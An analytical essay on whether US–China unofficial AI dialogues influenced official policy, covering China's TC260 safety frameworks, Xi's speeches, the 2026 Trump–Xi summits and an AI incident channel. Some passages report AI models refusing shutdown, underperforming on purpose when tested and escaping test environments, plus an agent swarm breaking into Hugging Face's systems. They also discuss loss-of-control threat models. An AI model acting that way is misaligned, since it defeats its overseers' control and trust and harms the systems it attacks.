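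The strongest rival explanation is the negotiation between the two governments. Biden's aides had hoped for a commitment on nuclear weapons at the summit of November 2023. They did not get one, and said Sullivan would keep discussing it with Wang Yi, China's senior foreign-policy official. Other unofficial meetings may also deserve some credit. The Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, and GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, had been bringing together experts from the five recognised nuclear powers since 2022. The organisers also consulted those countries' disarmament ambassadors, according to the Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface*.

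The dialogue therefore probably did not give either government the idea, but it may have made the idea easier for Beijing to accept. Lawfare suggests that China may have hesitated in 2023 partly because the proposal was American, since people tend to discount an offer from an adversary. Sullivan likewise says that Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk. A Chinese expert could tell those officials that his own colleagues had examined the principle and thought it served China, which no American negotiator could credibly do. There would be almost no evidence of this contribution unless a Chinese official described it.

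The Lima promise also required little of either side. Hardly anyone wants a machine to decide to launch nuclear weapons, and neither side will inspect the other's command system to check compliance. An earlier unofficial dialogue had asked the two governments to address the danger of a cyberattack disabling or confusing nuclear command systems. According to Jiang (2026), the governments' agreements did not reflect this advice. Following it could have meant limiting espionage and cyber operations that both militaries value. Anyone who judges track two by Lima alone will overestimate how often its ideas reach governments.

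After the summit, the presidents' agreement in turn influenced the unofficial talks by giving experts an official text to build on. Participants in the Geneva roundtable of December 2024 discussed how to make the Lima agreement work. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, cites the agreement as evidence of a growing international consensus.

### What secrecy buys and what it costs

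The meetings differ in how much outsiders can learn about them.

| Dialogue | Who convenes it | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua | a think tank and a university centre | definitions from each side, occasional papers, interviews |
| Thailand series | not named by its participants | interviews with American participants |
| Digital economy | an American non-profit and a Chinese fund | agreed recommendations and the delegates' names |
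| Singapore Consensus | Singapore's government | a full report with the contributors' names |

Meserole thinks that early privacy took pressure off the Brookings talks and helped the participants trust one another. The teams kept quiet partly so that Washington and Beijing could gain the confidence to deal with each other directly. Privacy can also protect governments, because a minister can let experts try out an idea that he would have to reject if asked about it in public.

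But a secret agreement can influence only the officials its participants can reach. Legislators cannot cite it, other scientists cannot correct it, and citizens cannot ask their government why it has ignored it. If the participants lose their contacts when an administration changes, the agreement may have no further effect. Secrecy also makes it nearly impossible to prove that an idea passed from a dialogue to officials, as the lack of a documented path to Lima shows. The IDAIS scientists publish their text, so anyone can quote it, but they have reason to leave out whatever would embarrass a signatory at home.

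Organisers can keep the conversation private and still publish something afterwards. Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises four meetings from 2024 and 2025, and participants had time to consider what to release before it was published. In Geneva the convenors wrote a summary and stated that it was not a consensus document, so nobody had to defend every sentence. Outsiders can learn the ideas from such summaries, but not who resisted them or changed their mind.

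### What participants can safely discuss

Participants can tell each other too much even when their discussions are confidential. In an analysis for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, Guest and Williams argue that discussing a subject is unlikely to help a rival build more dangerous systems if nobody has to reveal unpublished technical details. They also argue that it is unlikely to expose a country's capabilities if nobody draws on private knowledge of what its systems can do.

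By this rule, Guest and Williams consider many subjects low-risk. Participants can compare national regulations, discuss what an international institution should look like, or work out together how AI might cause a catastrophe. They can usually explain how companies test models before release and how countries might keep dangerous systems from spreading.

Technical safety work is more delicate because a method that makes an AI system follow its makers' instructions can also make it more useful to an army. Guest and Williams therefore favour research that adds little to a system's abilities, such as methods for detecting unusual behaviour or keeping several AI systems safe when they interact.

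Participants can also reveal information by accident. If a researcher mentions that her company has started testing its models for a particular dangerous ability, listeners may infer that the models are close to having it. A delegation that keeps bringing up AI-designed pathogens may seem to know about a recent advance. The imaginary countries in the war games help because a player can describe how a crisis might escalate without saying what his own military's weapons can do.

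Guest and Williams admit that many of these conversations would be more productive if participants could use their private knowledge. A dialogue that follows their rule closely will contain few facts that are not already public. Secrecy then mainly protects opinions about matters such as how seriously a government takes a danger or which of its ministries is blocking an agreement. Those opinions may be what the other side most needs to hear. Guest and Williams also value common knowledge of the dangers, because it reduces the fear that a rival will be reckless out of ignorance. Meserole's memos had the same purpose.

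### How far to believe the participants

Nearly all these reports come from people with a stake in the meetings. Kahl led a delegation, Hass and Xiao help to run the dialogue, and Brookings and Tsinghua raise money for it. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation is one of the donors, said at the public discussion that publishing the glossary led to the progress on nuclear weapons. But the teams published it in August 2024, months after Sullivan's negotiations had begun. Sullivan has a stake too, since he negotiated the Lima statement and has reason to emphasise how hard that was.

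Participants' testimony is most useful about what happened in the meetings. Schneider knows whether a war game helped people speak more freely, and Shanahan knows whether he had misunderstood a Chinese definition, but neither can see why a government later changed its position. Participants are also more believable when they admit something unwelcome. Hass says that some rounds seemed to make no progress, and Edelman concedes that track two cannot claim better access than official diplomacy.

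The Chinese participants' accounts need particular care. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity expert on the Chinese team, stressed that he was giving only his own view when he spoke publicly about advanced AI. Schneider remarked that the United States had published policies on military AI, while the Americans in the dialogue were still waiting for similar statements from China. If Chinese participants can say less in public than Americans can, the published record will overstate the American contribution.

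The fact that the meetings have continued is also weak evidence of their influence. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams met three more times between January 2025 and June 2026, but the two governments went more than two years without an official dialogue on AI, which Xiao (2026) finds remarkable in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. The experts kept talking throughout that time, and it took a meeting between Trump and Xi in May 2026 for the governments to agree to resume their dialogue.

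## Chinese official texts compared with the scientists' statements

In March 2024, the IDAIS scientists presented their red lines to senior officials in Beijing. Six months later, a standards committee under China's internet regulator warned that AI might one day try to "seize control from humans". If the scientists' meetings changed any official position, this warning is one of the most likely places to see the change. China's government had been writing about loss of control for nearly two years when it agreed in May 2026 to resume talks on AI with Washington.

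### The texts and their authority

The committee, known as TC260, has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. It works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful regulator of the internet and AI. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) points out that the framework is not binding, but that TC260 can quickly turn it into binding standards. Four months after version 1.0, the committee drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, are already in force.

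A speech by Xi Jinping has far more authority, because ministries and companies look to it for direction, but it is usually less exact. The authority of the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 is less clear. The foreign ministry put it on its website, and MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) treats it as the ministry's statement. Concordia AI notes that it was issued in the name of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and that no ministry has publicly taken responsibility for implementing it.

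Scientists and officials have alternately issued warnings since 2023. The scientists' warnings include the IDAIS statements and the *Science* paper *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan of Tsinghua.

| Date | Who | What they wrote or said about control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | China's UN ambassador | the world must ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" |
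| October 2023 | scientists at Ditchley | future systems might escape human control |
| March 2024 | scientists in Beijing | no system should copy or improve itself without approval, or unduly increase its power |
| May 2024 | Bengio and colleagues | risk of "an irreversible loss of human control" |
| September 2024 | TC260, framework 1.0 | AI might replicate itself, seek power and try to take control |
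| July 2025 | scientists in Shanghai | some systems already undermine their makers' control |
| July 2025 | Action Plan | only the general aim of "controllable" AI |
| September 2025 | TC260, framework 2.0 | AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence; "preventing loss of control" becomes a principle |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping | loss of control of AI; AI should "always remain under human control" |
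| September 2026 | TC260, framework 3.0 | some models already deceive testers and resist shutdown |

### From a distant possibility to a present one

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists loss of control last in its final group of risks, after discrimination and disruption of the social order. A single sentence describes AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to take control from people. The heading places this risk "in the future".

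A year later the committee took the danger more seriously. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, version 2.0 added that AI might reach this point through a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. An expert commentary on the regulator's website said the new principle of preventing loss of control was meant to guard against threats to human survival. Sheehan and Singer add that the committee recommended circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. The drafters also created a third category of risks, alongside flaws in the technology and harm from its use. It covers wider effects on society, such as lost jobs, and SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) translates its name as "derivative".

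The Action Plan came between these two versions, but the English text that Geopolitechs (2025) published mentions neither loss of control nor red lines. The plan proposes safety testing, sharing information about threats, and research to make AI easier to interpret. The scientists in Venice had asked for similar things, but so had many others. The plan also calls AI a potential "international public good", and Premier Li Qiang called it a global public good when he opened the conference. The Venice scientists had used nearly the same phrase ten months earlier, but for AI safety, whereas Li wanted countries to share the technology itself. The similar wording is therefore not enough to show that the scientists influenced the official position.

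Xi addressed the same conference in July 2026. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that he had used the word 失控 (loss of control) at a Politburo meeting in January, but about future technologies in general. His public speech in Shanghai contains his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI.

Parts of Xi's wording were already in the framework. He distinguished "inherent and secondary" risks, 内生和衍生风险, which are TC260's names for two of its three categories. His demand that AI always remain under human control also closely matches a clause in version 2.0, which Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) quotes as 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下. The speech then seems to have influenced TC260 in turn. Xi called for new laws, technical monitoring of risks and emergency response,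 and two months later the committee put the same items, in the same order, into its principle on loss of control. The framework is therefore the first place to look for the scientists' influence on the speech.

Version 3.0 of the framework appeared on 14 September 2026. The official announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists the regulator's technical centre and the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies among the drafters. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) states that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own development through recursive self-improvement (自我递归提升), meaning that AI systems help to build better ones. It adds that whether the speed and direction of this development will exceed what people can foresee and control "needs attention and vigilance". A boxed passage describes models that refused to stop when told to, performed worse on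 purpose when they noticed they were being tested, and broke out of test environments into real systems. Two years earlier, the committee's list of risks did not include models deceiving their testers.

### What the Chinese words cover

失控 ("loss of control") is an ordinary word for anything that gets out of hand, and officials use it more broadly than the scientists do. In version 3.0 it covers a single robot malfunctioning in a warehouse (单体失控) as well as AI agents that break their instructions. Version 2.0 has a section on "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which is about terrorists acquiring that knowledge. Li Qiang, the legal scholar (not the premier) who wrote the Tsinghua entry, found no established Chinese definition of the term for AI. He proposed defining it as a system not pursuing the goals people intended, or people being unable to effectively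 supervise and intervene in it.

The opposite word, 可控 (controllable), is older in Chinese policy and even broader. Arcesati says it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. In an essay published in the party's main theory journal the day before Xi spoke, human control included preserving people's judgement and power in an age of AI. Arcesati therefore doubts that Xi's speech shows a fear of misaligned systems in the sense AI safety researchers mean. Sheehan and Singer illustrate the ambiguity by writing that AI escaping human control would also escape the party's control.

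The boxed passage in version 3.0 weakens this doubt, at least for the committee. Refusing a shutdown command and hiding abilities from testers are the behaviours that worry the IDAIS scientists, and a regulator would have reason to object to them even without an interest in censorship. Some Chinese officials now use 失控 in the scientists' sense, though they still use it in other senses too.

### Loss of control and the four tests

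Two of the five red lines from March 2024, on self-replication and on seeking power, have close counterparts in the framework published that September, and these are more specific than a general wish for human control. But the committee included self-awareness, which the scientists had not mentioned, and left out deception, the red line that protects the others. Drafters working from the Beijing statement would probably have kept deception, so the two groups seem more likely to have drawn on the same literature.

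The Beijing statement and the *Science* paper both came before version 1.0. TC260 published that version only a day after the Venice meeting ended, so the meeting can't have contributed. But the government's general concern about control did not begin with the dialogues. In July 2023, three months before the first IDAIS meeting, Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", as MIRI records. That concern may still owe something to scientists, since Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who joined IDAIS later, warned the Council that month that AI could cause human extinction.

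The best-documented route to the top of the Chinese system runs through Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University. He briefed the 24 members of the Politburo on AI in April 2025. Three months later, at the World AI Conference, he warned that once AI takes charge of its own training it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". The preface to version 3.0 pairs the same two ideas, foresight (预判) and control (掌控), and gives the same cause, which makes this the closest match between an expert's words and an official text.

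Zheng's warning does not trace back to IDAIS, however. Concordia AI describes his speech and the scientists' dialogue, held in Shanghai the same week, without connecting them. He had not spoken publicly about such dangers before, and nobody has published what he told the Politburo, so the subject may not have come up there. If his warning did influence the drafters, it did so as Haas would expect, through his expertise and access to officials, without his meeting the other side.

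Some IDAIS signatories have official connections. Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. An official of the state planning agency confirmed in July 2025 that its founders had the government's support. The association gives the three a recognised position from which to advise, but it was only introduced in February 2025, too late to affect version 1.0 of the framework. Yao was also present when Geoffrey Hinton met Shanghai's party secretary, Chen Jining, two months before version 2.0. Fu Ying's ties are to the foreign ministry, while the framework comes from the cyberspace regulator, so she is better placed to influence Chinese diplomats' statements than TC260's texts.

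None of these links includes a document in which an official cites the scientists. Version 1.0 states that it implements Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, and version 3.0 cites industry reports for its boxed passage. An expert quoted by China Daily said that with version 2.0 China was responding to international "consensus concepts", but his examples, trustworthy AI and AI for good, did not come from IDAIS.

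The older doctrine of controllability is a rival explanation for much of the official text. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2024) quotes the 2023 initiative as asking for AI to become more controllable (可控), and a ministry told to keep AI controllable will eventually list the ways it could become uncontrollable. The doctrine does not explain why the list includes self-replication and power seeking. To include those, the committee needed someone who knew AI safety research, though that person need not have attended a dialogue.

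Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, offers another explanation in the DigiChina forum. She argues that while Chinese models lagged, officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and were content to regulate applications. In her view, the problem becomes China's own as its models approach the frontier. This fits the prominence Xi gave the subject in 2026, but it fits version 1.0 less well, because the committee described AI seizing control when Chinese models were further behind.

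Lu also thinks that a country seeking leadership must show that it shares other countries' concerns. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai as a bid to compete with the United States over global governance. Xi was speaking to foreign governments as well as his own, so the wish to lead may well have influenced what he said. That wish is a weaker explanation of the framework. TC260 publishes each version in English, and the regulator promoted version 2.0 as helping international cooperation, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025). But the regulator chose to release it during China's cybersecurity week, not at the UN General Assembly a week later. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the main audience is domestic, which makes the text better evidence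 of what Chinese regulators think.

Recent incidents explain much of what is new in version 3.0. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that on 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the regulator, called for vigilance about models that escape test environments and attack real systems. OpenAI's agents had done this to the AI company Hugging Face in July. The scientists had been warning about such behaviour for over two years, but after these incidents the drafters no longer needed scientists to persuade them of the risk.

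The dialogues therefore did not start the government's concern. They may have been one of several ways a scenario familiar to AI safety researchers reached the people drafting the first framework, most plausibly through the officials who met the scientists in March 2024. A researcher could look for further evidence by comparing the organisations that TC260 thanks in each version of the framework with the employers of the IDAIS signatories. Any overlap would show who could have passed on the idea, but not whether anyone did.

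### Why red lines did not follow

The scientists' best attempt to get their ideas into official texts was the red lines they took to officials in Beijing. The meeting came before the texts, and the scientists also raised loss of control there, so both ideas had an equally good route into policy. Yet neither the Action Plan nor the principles of version 3.0 contain the phrase 红线 (red line).

Chinese officials prefer the term 底线 (bottom line) to "red line". The principles of version 3.0 call for strictly holding the "safety bottom line" (严守安全底线). The day after its release, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China is committed to "the bottom line of security", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The two expressions overlap in everyday Chinese, and either can mean a limit that nobody may pass. But the scientists specified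 their red lines, while the principles call for defending a minimum of safety without saying what would breach it.

The committee has developed a detailed system for grading risks. Since version 2.0 of its framework, it has sorted them into five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how many use it. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a summary by the state broadcaster 央广网, stresses that version 3.0 puts more weight on grading and on matching safeguards to the level of risk.

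The Beijing red line would forbid a model able to copy itself to other computers without permission, even if only twenty researchers used it. Under the grading system, the model's small scale would count in its favour and its intelligence against it, and a regulator would choose safeguards to suit the result. The regulator can adjust these safeguards as the technology changes, which is an advantage when nobody is sure which abilities will prove dangerous. The drawback is that neither companies nor foreign governments know in advance that something is forbidden.

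In September 2026 a scholar at a think tank tied to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, argued for graded responses rather than an abstract red line. One scholar does not speak for the ministry, but the argument is consistent with what TC260 has written since 2025.

Chinese laboratories have used the term "red lines" more than official texts have. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed yellow and red lines for AI in 2024. In July 2025 his laboratory published a framework with Concordia AI that sets red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers including self-replication, strategic deception and uncontrolled AI research. The laboratory was also a partner in the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai that month. An official of the state planning agency praised the laboratory's "45-degree law", the idea that safety should improve in proportion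 to ability, as a leading Chinese example, but there is no sign that he took up its red lines.

This contrast is informative because the scientists had the same access in both cases. Officials could accept that AI might escape control without giving anything up, and the idea suited a doctrine they already had. Red lines would have restricted both the government and Chinese companies, especially with the international audit that the Beijing scientists wanted. Rouhana argued that a stronger party takes from a workshop only what suits it, and this also seems to apply here to a government and its own experts.

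The gap may be narrowing. Version 3.0 commits its supporters to "actively study" consensus norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks (灾难性风险), and those norms could one day include prohibitions. If regulators banned whatever reached the fifth grade, the ban would amount to a red line. The scientists have moved too, since the testing thresholds they asked for in London are much closer to grading. They might have been responding to the Chinese approach, or to models that were already close to the old red lines.

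### Whether the two sides fear the same things

Chan (2026) argues in *China is scared of AI* that Western safety experts too often assume China shares their worries. He says Chinese policymakers mostly fear political and social harm, such as chatbots that give forbidden answers about Tiananmen Square, fake videos of leaders, emotional dependence on AI, or a movement that could threaten the Communist Party. American companies expect recursive self-improvement to bring a takeoff soon, but Chinese companies, which have less computing power, think a takeoff is a long way off. Chinese officials seem to agree, so they would see little reason to slow down.

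China's binding rules are evidence for his view. Most new public-facing models must be registered with the government and pass tests before release. The Ditchley scientists asked for something similar in 2023, but they wanted registration for models above a certain level of capability, and Sheehan and Singer find that control of political content has been the main motive for China's binding rules. The framework's lists of risks also go far beyond the scientists' concerns. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), a Korean commentary, observes that version 3.0 includes the disaster risks that worry Americans and adds cognitive warfare, threats to cultural diversity and limits on carbon emissions.

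Chan's claim about takeoff is harder to reconcile with version 3.0, which came out four days before his article. Version 3.0 describes AI as already showing signs of improving itself. Chan acknowledges that Beijing has begun to take runaway AI more seriously. Regulators have also started to act. In May 2026 they issued guidelines that name "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and tell developers to be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. They are now drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, who knows the experts in both countries, told Outlook India that they largely agree about the risks and differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised". This is compatible with Chan's argument, since Tse was describing experts and Chan was mostly describing officials.

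MIRI, an American non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, interprets the Chinese statements more hopefully. Its April 2026 memo collects them as evidence that Beijing wants to coordinate. Besides Zhang Jun's remark about a stop button, the memo quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who warned at Davos in January 2025 against "reckless competition among countries". It also cites a 2024 article in The Economist reporting that a party meeting that July listed AI among dangers such as biohazards and natural disasters and called for monitoring AI safety.

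Xi's speech three months after the memo supports part of this reading. But MIRI chose quotations that support its case, and some are from scientists such as Zeng Yi and Xiao Qian, who take part in the unofficial dialogues. Their fears are evidence of the government's position only if the government has adopted them. Most of the official remarks were made to foreign audiences and commit China to discussion, usually within the United Nations. Ding's phrase also resembles the Ditchley scientists' plea to "rein in reckless competition", but common wording can easily be mistaken for influence.

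Chan's proposal is close to Kelman's method. Before debating a slowdown or a treaty, he writes, each country should acknowledge how the other sees the risks of AI. Since 2024 TC260 has listed export controls that cut off chips and software among the safety risks of AI itself, a subject the IDAIS scientists have kept out of their full texts. Chan's proposal would therefore be uncomfortable for American officials, who would have to include their own government's policy among the dangers to summarise China's view accurately.

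## American policy and the talks between the two governments

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Singer, who studies China's AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, says the talks made no meaningful progress.

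This account is American, and a Chinese delegate might say he had come to discuss the American policy that most harmed his country. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* takes a more favorable view of the Geneva talks. It treats the presidents' agreement on nuclear weapons that November as a result of the talks, though others also claim credit for it.

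### Why the scientists' agreement did not help in Geneva

Seven months before the Geneva talks, scientists from both countries wrote at Ditchley that future AI systems might escape human control. Two months before the talks, they presented their red lines for AI to senior officials in Beijing. The two delegations still did not agree on what to discuss, which suggests that governments do not easily adopt concerns that experts share.

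The scientists had acknowledged a common danger, but in Singer's account the Chinese officials came to the talks with a grievance about export controls. Neither of the scientists' statements had mentioned these controls, so the delegations had no shared wording on the subject that divided them. A Chinese diplomat could have accepted the whole Ditchley text and still preferred to spend the day on chips, as Burton's theory predicts.

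The scientists also had few ways of reaching the Chinese delegation. Few of the Ditchley signatories worked in China, and nobody has published evidence that any of them briefed the officials who went to Geneva. The IDAIS organisers did not name the officials who welcomed the red lines in March, so they may have had no say in the delegation's instructions. The Americans already wanted to talk about extreme risks, so the scientists could only have helped by influencing the Chinese side.

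Another reason may be that when only one side is badly frightened, the other can demand something in return for cooperating. Singer describes a possible "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would ease its controls on advanced chips in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety, and says that Washington rejected it in 2024. If Chinese officials thought the Americans feared AI more than China did, it made sense to open negotiations by asking for chips. A joint statement by scientists does not remove that incentive unless it convinces Chinese officials that AI endangers China as much as the United States.

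Singer believes the fear had become more equal by 2026. As evidence, he cites the Shanghai AI Laboratory's development of its own tests for extreme risks, with results that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found similar to his company's. The laboratory was a partner in the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai, but Singer does not mention the dialogue.

### Three summits in 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and he and Xi agreed that their governments would talk about AI again. According to AI Safety in China, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent called talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements and said they would aim to keep powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. Four days later, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the agreement but gave no agenda, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*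 (2026). Bessent expected the talks to start within eight weeks, but they started after eighteen.

On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, the vice-premier in charge of China's economic policy, in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a channel for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. When Xi came to Washington later that week, the presidents agreed to set it up. They also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to the White House account in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry nevertheless called the new forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

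In his speech of 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Neither subject was in the Chinese summary of the September agreement. The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and should keep AI under human control, as he had urged in his July speech.

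On 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) judged that the trip had mostly produced agreements to keep talking.

| Summit | What American officials reported | What Chinese officials reported |
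|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | talks on "AI protocols", aimed at non-state actors | a dialogue between the governments, with no agenda |
| Washington, September | a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents | a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange in November |
| Shenzhen, November | human involvement in major military action; "joint guardrails" | closer communication on safety risks; AI always under human control |

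The American column becomes more specific with each summit, while the Chinese column does so to a much lesser extent. China may prefer general language in public, but a researcher who relied only on American announcements would overestimate how much the two governments had jointly acknowledged. The accounts of Shenzhen describe a conversation between the presidents and do not mention a working meeting of AI experts. The Straits Times expected the presidents to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

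### The incident channel and the scientists' proposals

The incident channel is the most concrete thing the two governments have agreed on. The scientists had proposed something similar in Venice in September 2024, when they asked national safety authorities to agree on how to report incidents and plan for emergencies.

The channel only loosely matches what the scientists proposed. In Venice, they wanted an international body that would also handle the registration of models, while the channel connects two governments and only carries warnings. In London, they wanted early access for trusted defenders, which would also spread warnings, but from companies to the people who protect networks, and before an attack.

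Xiao Qian of Tsinghua made suggestions closer to the American proposal. On 12 May, just before Trump landed in Beijing, he called for communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents. Two days later Cai Cuihong of Fudan University asked for incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning. On 3 September Xiao went further and proposed "designated AI emergency contact points between relevant agencies" as a modest first step. Bessent announced the American proposal 17 days later. Even this similarity is weak evidence of influence, because governments have used direct lines in crises since the Cold War, and the American and Chinese defence ministries already have one.

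The timing allows for influence by both the scientists and Xiao. But the idea was already circulating widely by September, when the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, was recommending an "AI red phone". Xiao mentions IDAIS in her article only as one of the expert groups already discussing misuse by non-state actors, and does not attribute her own proposal to it.

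The proposal was American, which makes it harder to trace a path to it from the dialogues. If Chinese scholars had passed the idea to their own government, one would expect Beijing to have raised it, but Xiao complained in the same article that Beijing had not yet set out an agenda. The idea would therefore have had to reach the American Treasury through Americans. No account of an IDAIS meeting mentions an American official, and Trump's appointees had replaced the people whom the Brookings delegation knew in the Biden administration. Bessent spoke to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations seven weeks after he announced the proposal.

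No published document or named witness connects the scientists to the Trump administration's decision. Before the September summit, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, urged both governments to "get closer to the margins of the Track II AI dialogues" and to tell the experts what they needed to know. His advice suggests that officials had little contact with the scientists and were not already listening closely.

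### What else explains the channel

The cyber abilities of the 2026 models explain why Bessent, a finance minister, took an interest in AI safety. Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found software weaknesses that experts had missed for decades, and Bessent warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale. Mythos came out in April, the same month the scientists met in London and wrote about this danger. Bessent's stated aim in May, to keep such models from non-state actors, is close to the scientists' aim, but the models' abilities could have led both to it.

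The subject changed because of the attack on Hugging Face in July, when a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents broke into the company's systems during a test, without any criminal or terrorist directing them. In May Bessent had talked about models falling into the wrong hands. By November, according to EconoTimes, he was describing a way for either government to tell the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. Xiao adds that an open Chinese model from Z.ai helped contain the attack, so both countries' technology was involved. The attack explains why Washington wanted incident communication, but not where the idea came from, since the Chinese experts had asked for it two months earlier. It is the strongest alternative to the dialogues as an explanation for the change.

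Trade diplomacy explains the form and timing of the talks. China's commerce ministry said the September dialogue on AI took place within the regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and He were also negotiating tariffs and preparing a summit that had to produce results. Kimmel lists the wish for something to announce among the reasons governments agree to talks they do not intend to use. A channel for warnings suits that purpose because it requires little of either country and no change in policy.

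Pressure from company leaders is the weakest of the rival explanations. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter urging Washington to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Dario Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown appeared eight days before Bessent met He, but Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had already reported the planned talks in July. The governments also did not agree to what the companies had asked for. The companies' warnings probably made it easier for officials to discuss loss of control in public, but they do not explain the result.

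The channel between the two governments would very likely exist even if IDAIS had never met. Haas's theory fits this case better than Kelman's, because officials became uncertain after a shock and looked for expertise. However, the evidence suggests that the Americans found that expertise in companies and agencies at home.

### What the channel still needs

The governments have not said who will staff the channel, which incidents are worth reporting, or what either side should do after an alert. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

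Existing crisis lines between the two governments have a poor record. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary tried to call on the two militaries' crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua said in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) that the new alert mechanism would not require the two sides to trust each other first, only to acknowledge that they share vulnerabilities. This is true of setting it up, but using it requires some trust. A message that an American agent has escaped and is attacking Chinese networks helps only if the Chinese official who reads it believes that the attack is an accident.

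The players in the unofficial war game in Thailand had reached the same conclusion in 2024. Unofficial groups have spent years working on definitions, accident scenarios and rules for investigations, so officials would have an obvious reason to consult them. These groups could probably contribute more to how the channel works than they did to its creation.

### The promise about military AI

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had also reached an understanding about AI in war. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of it. In one, "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might cover only the order to begin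 a campaign.

Outsiders cannot tell which version the presidents accepted, because no written statement from the talks includes the agreement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. The published Chinese account has only Xi's general sentence about human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the promise would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. This is a weaker commitment than the Lima statement, which both governments put in writing.

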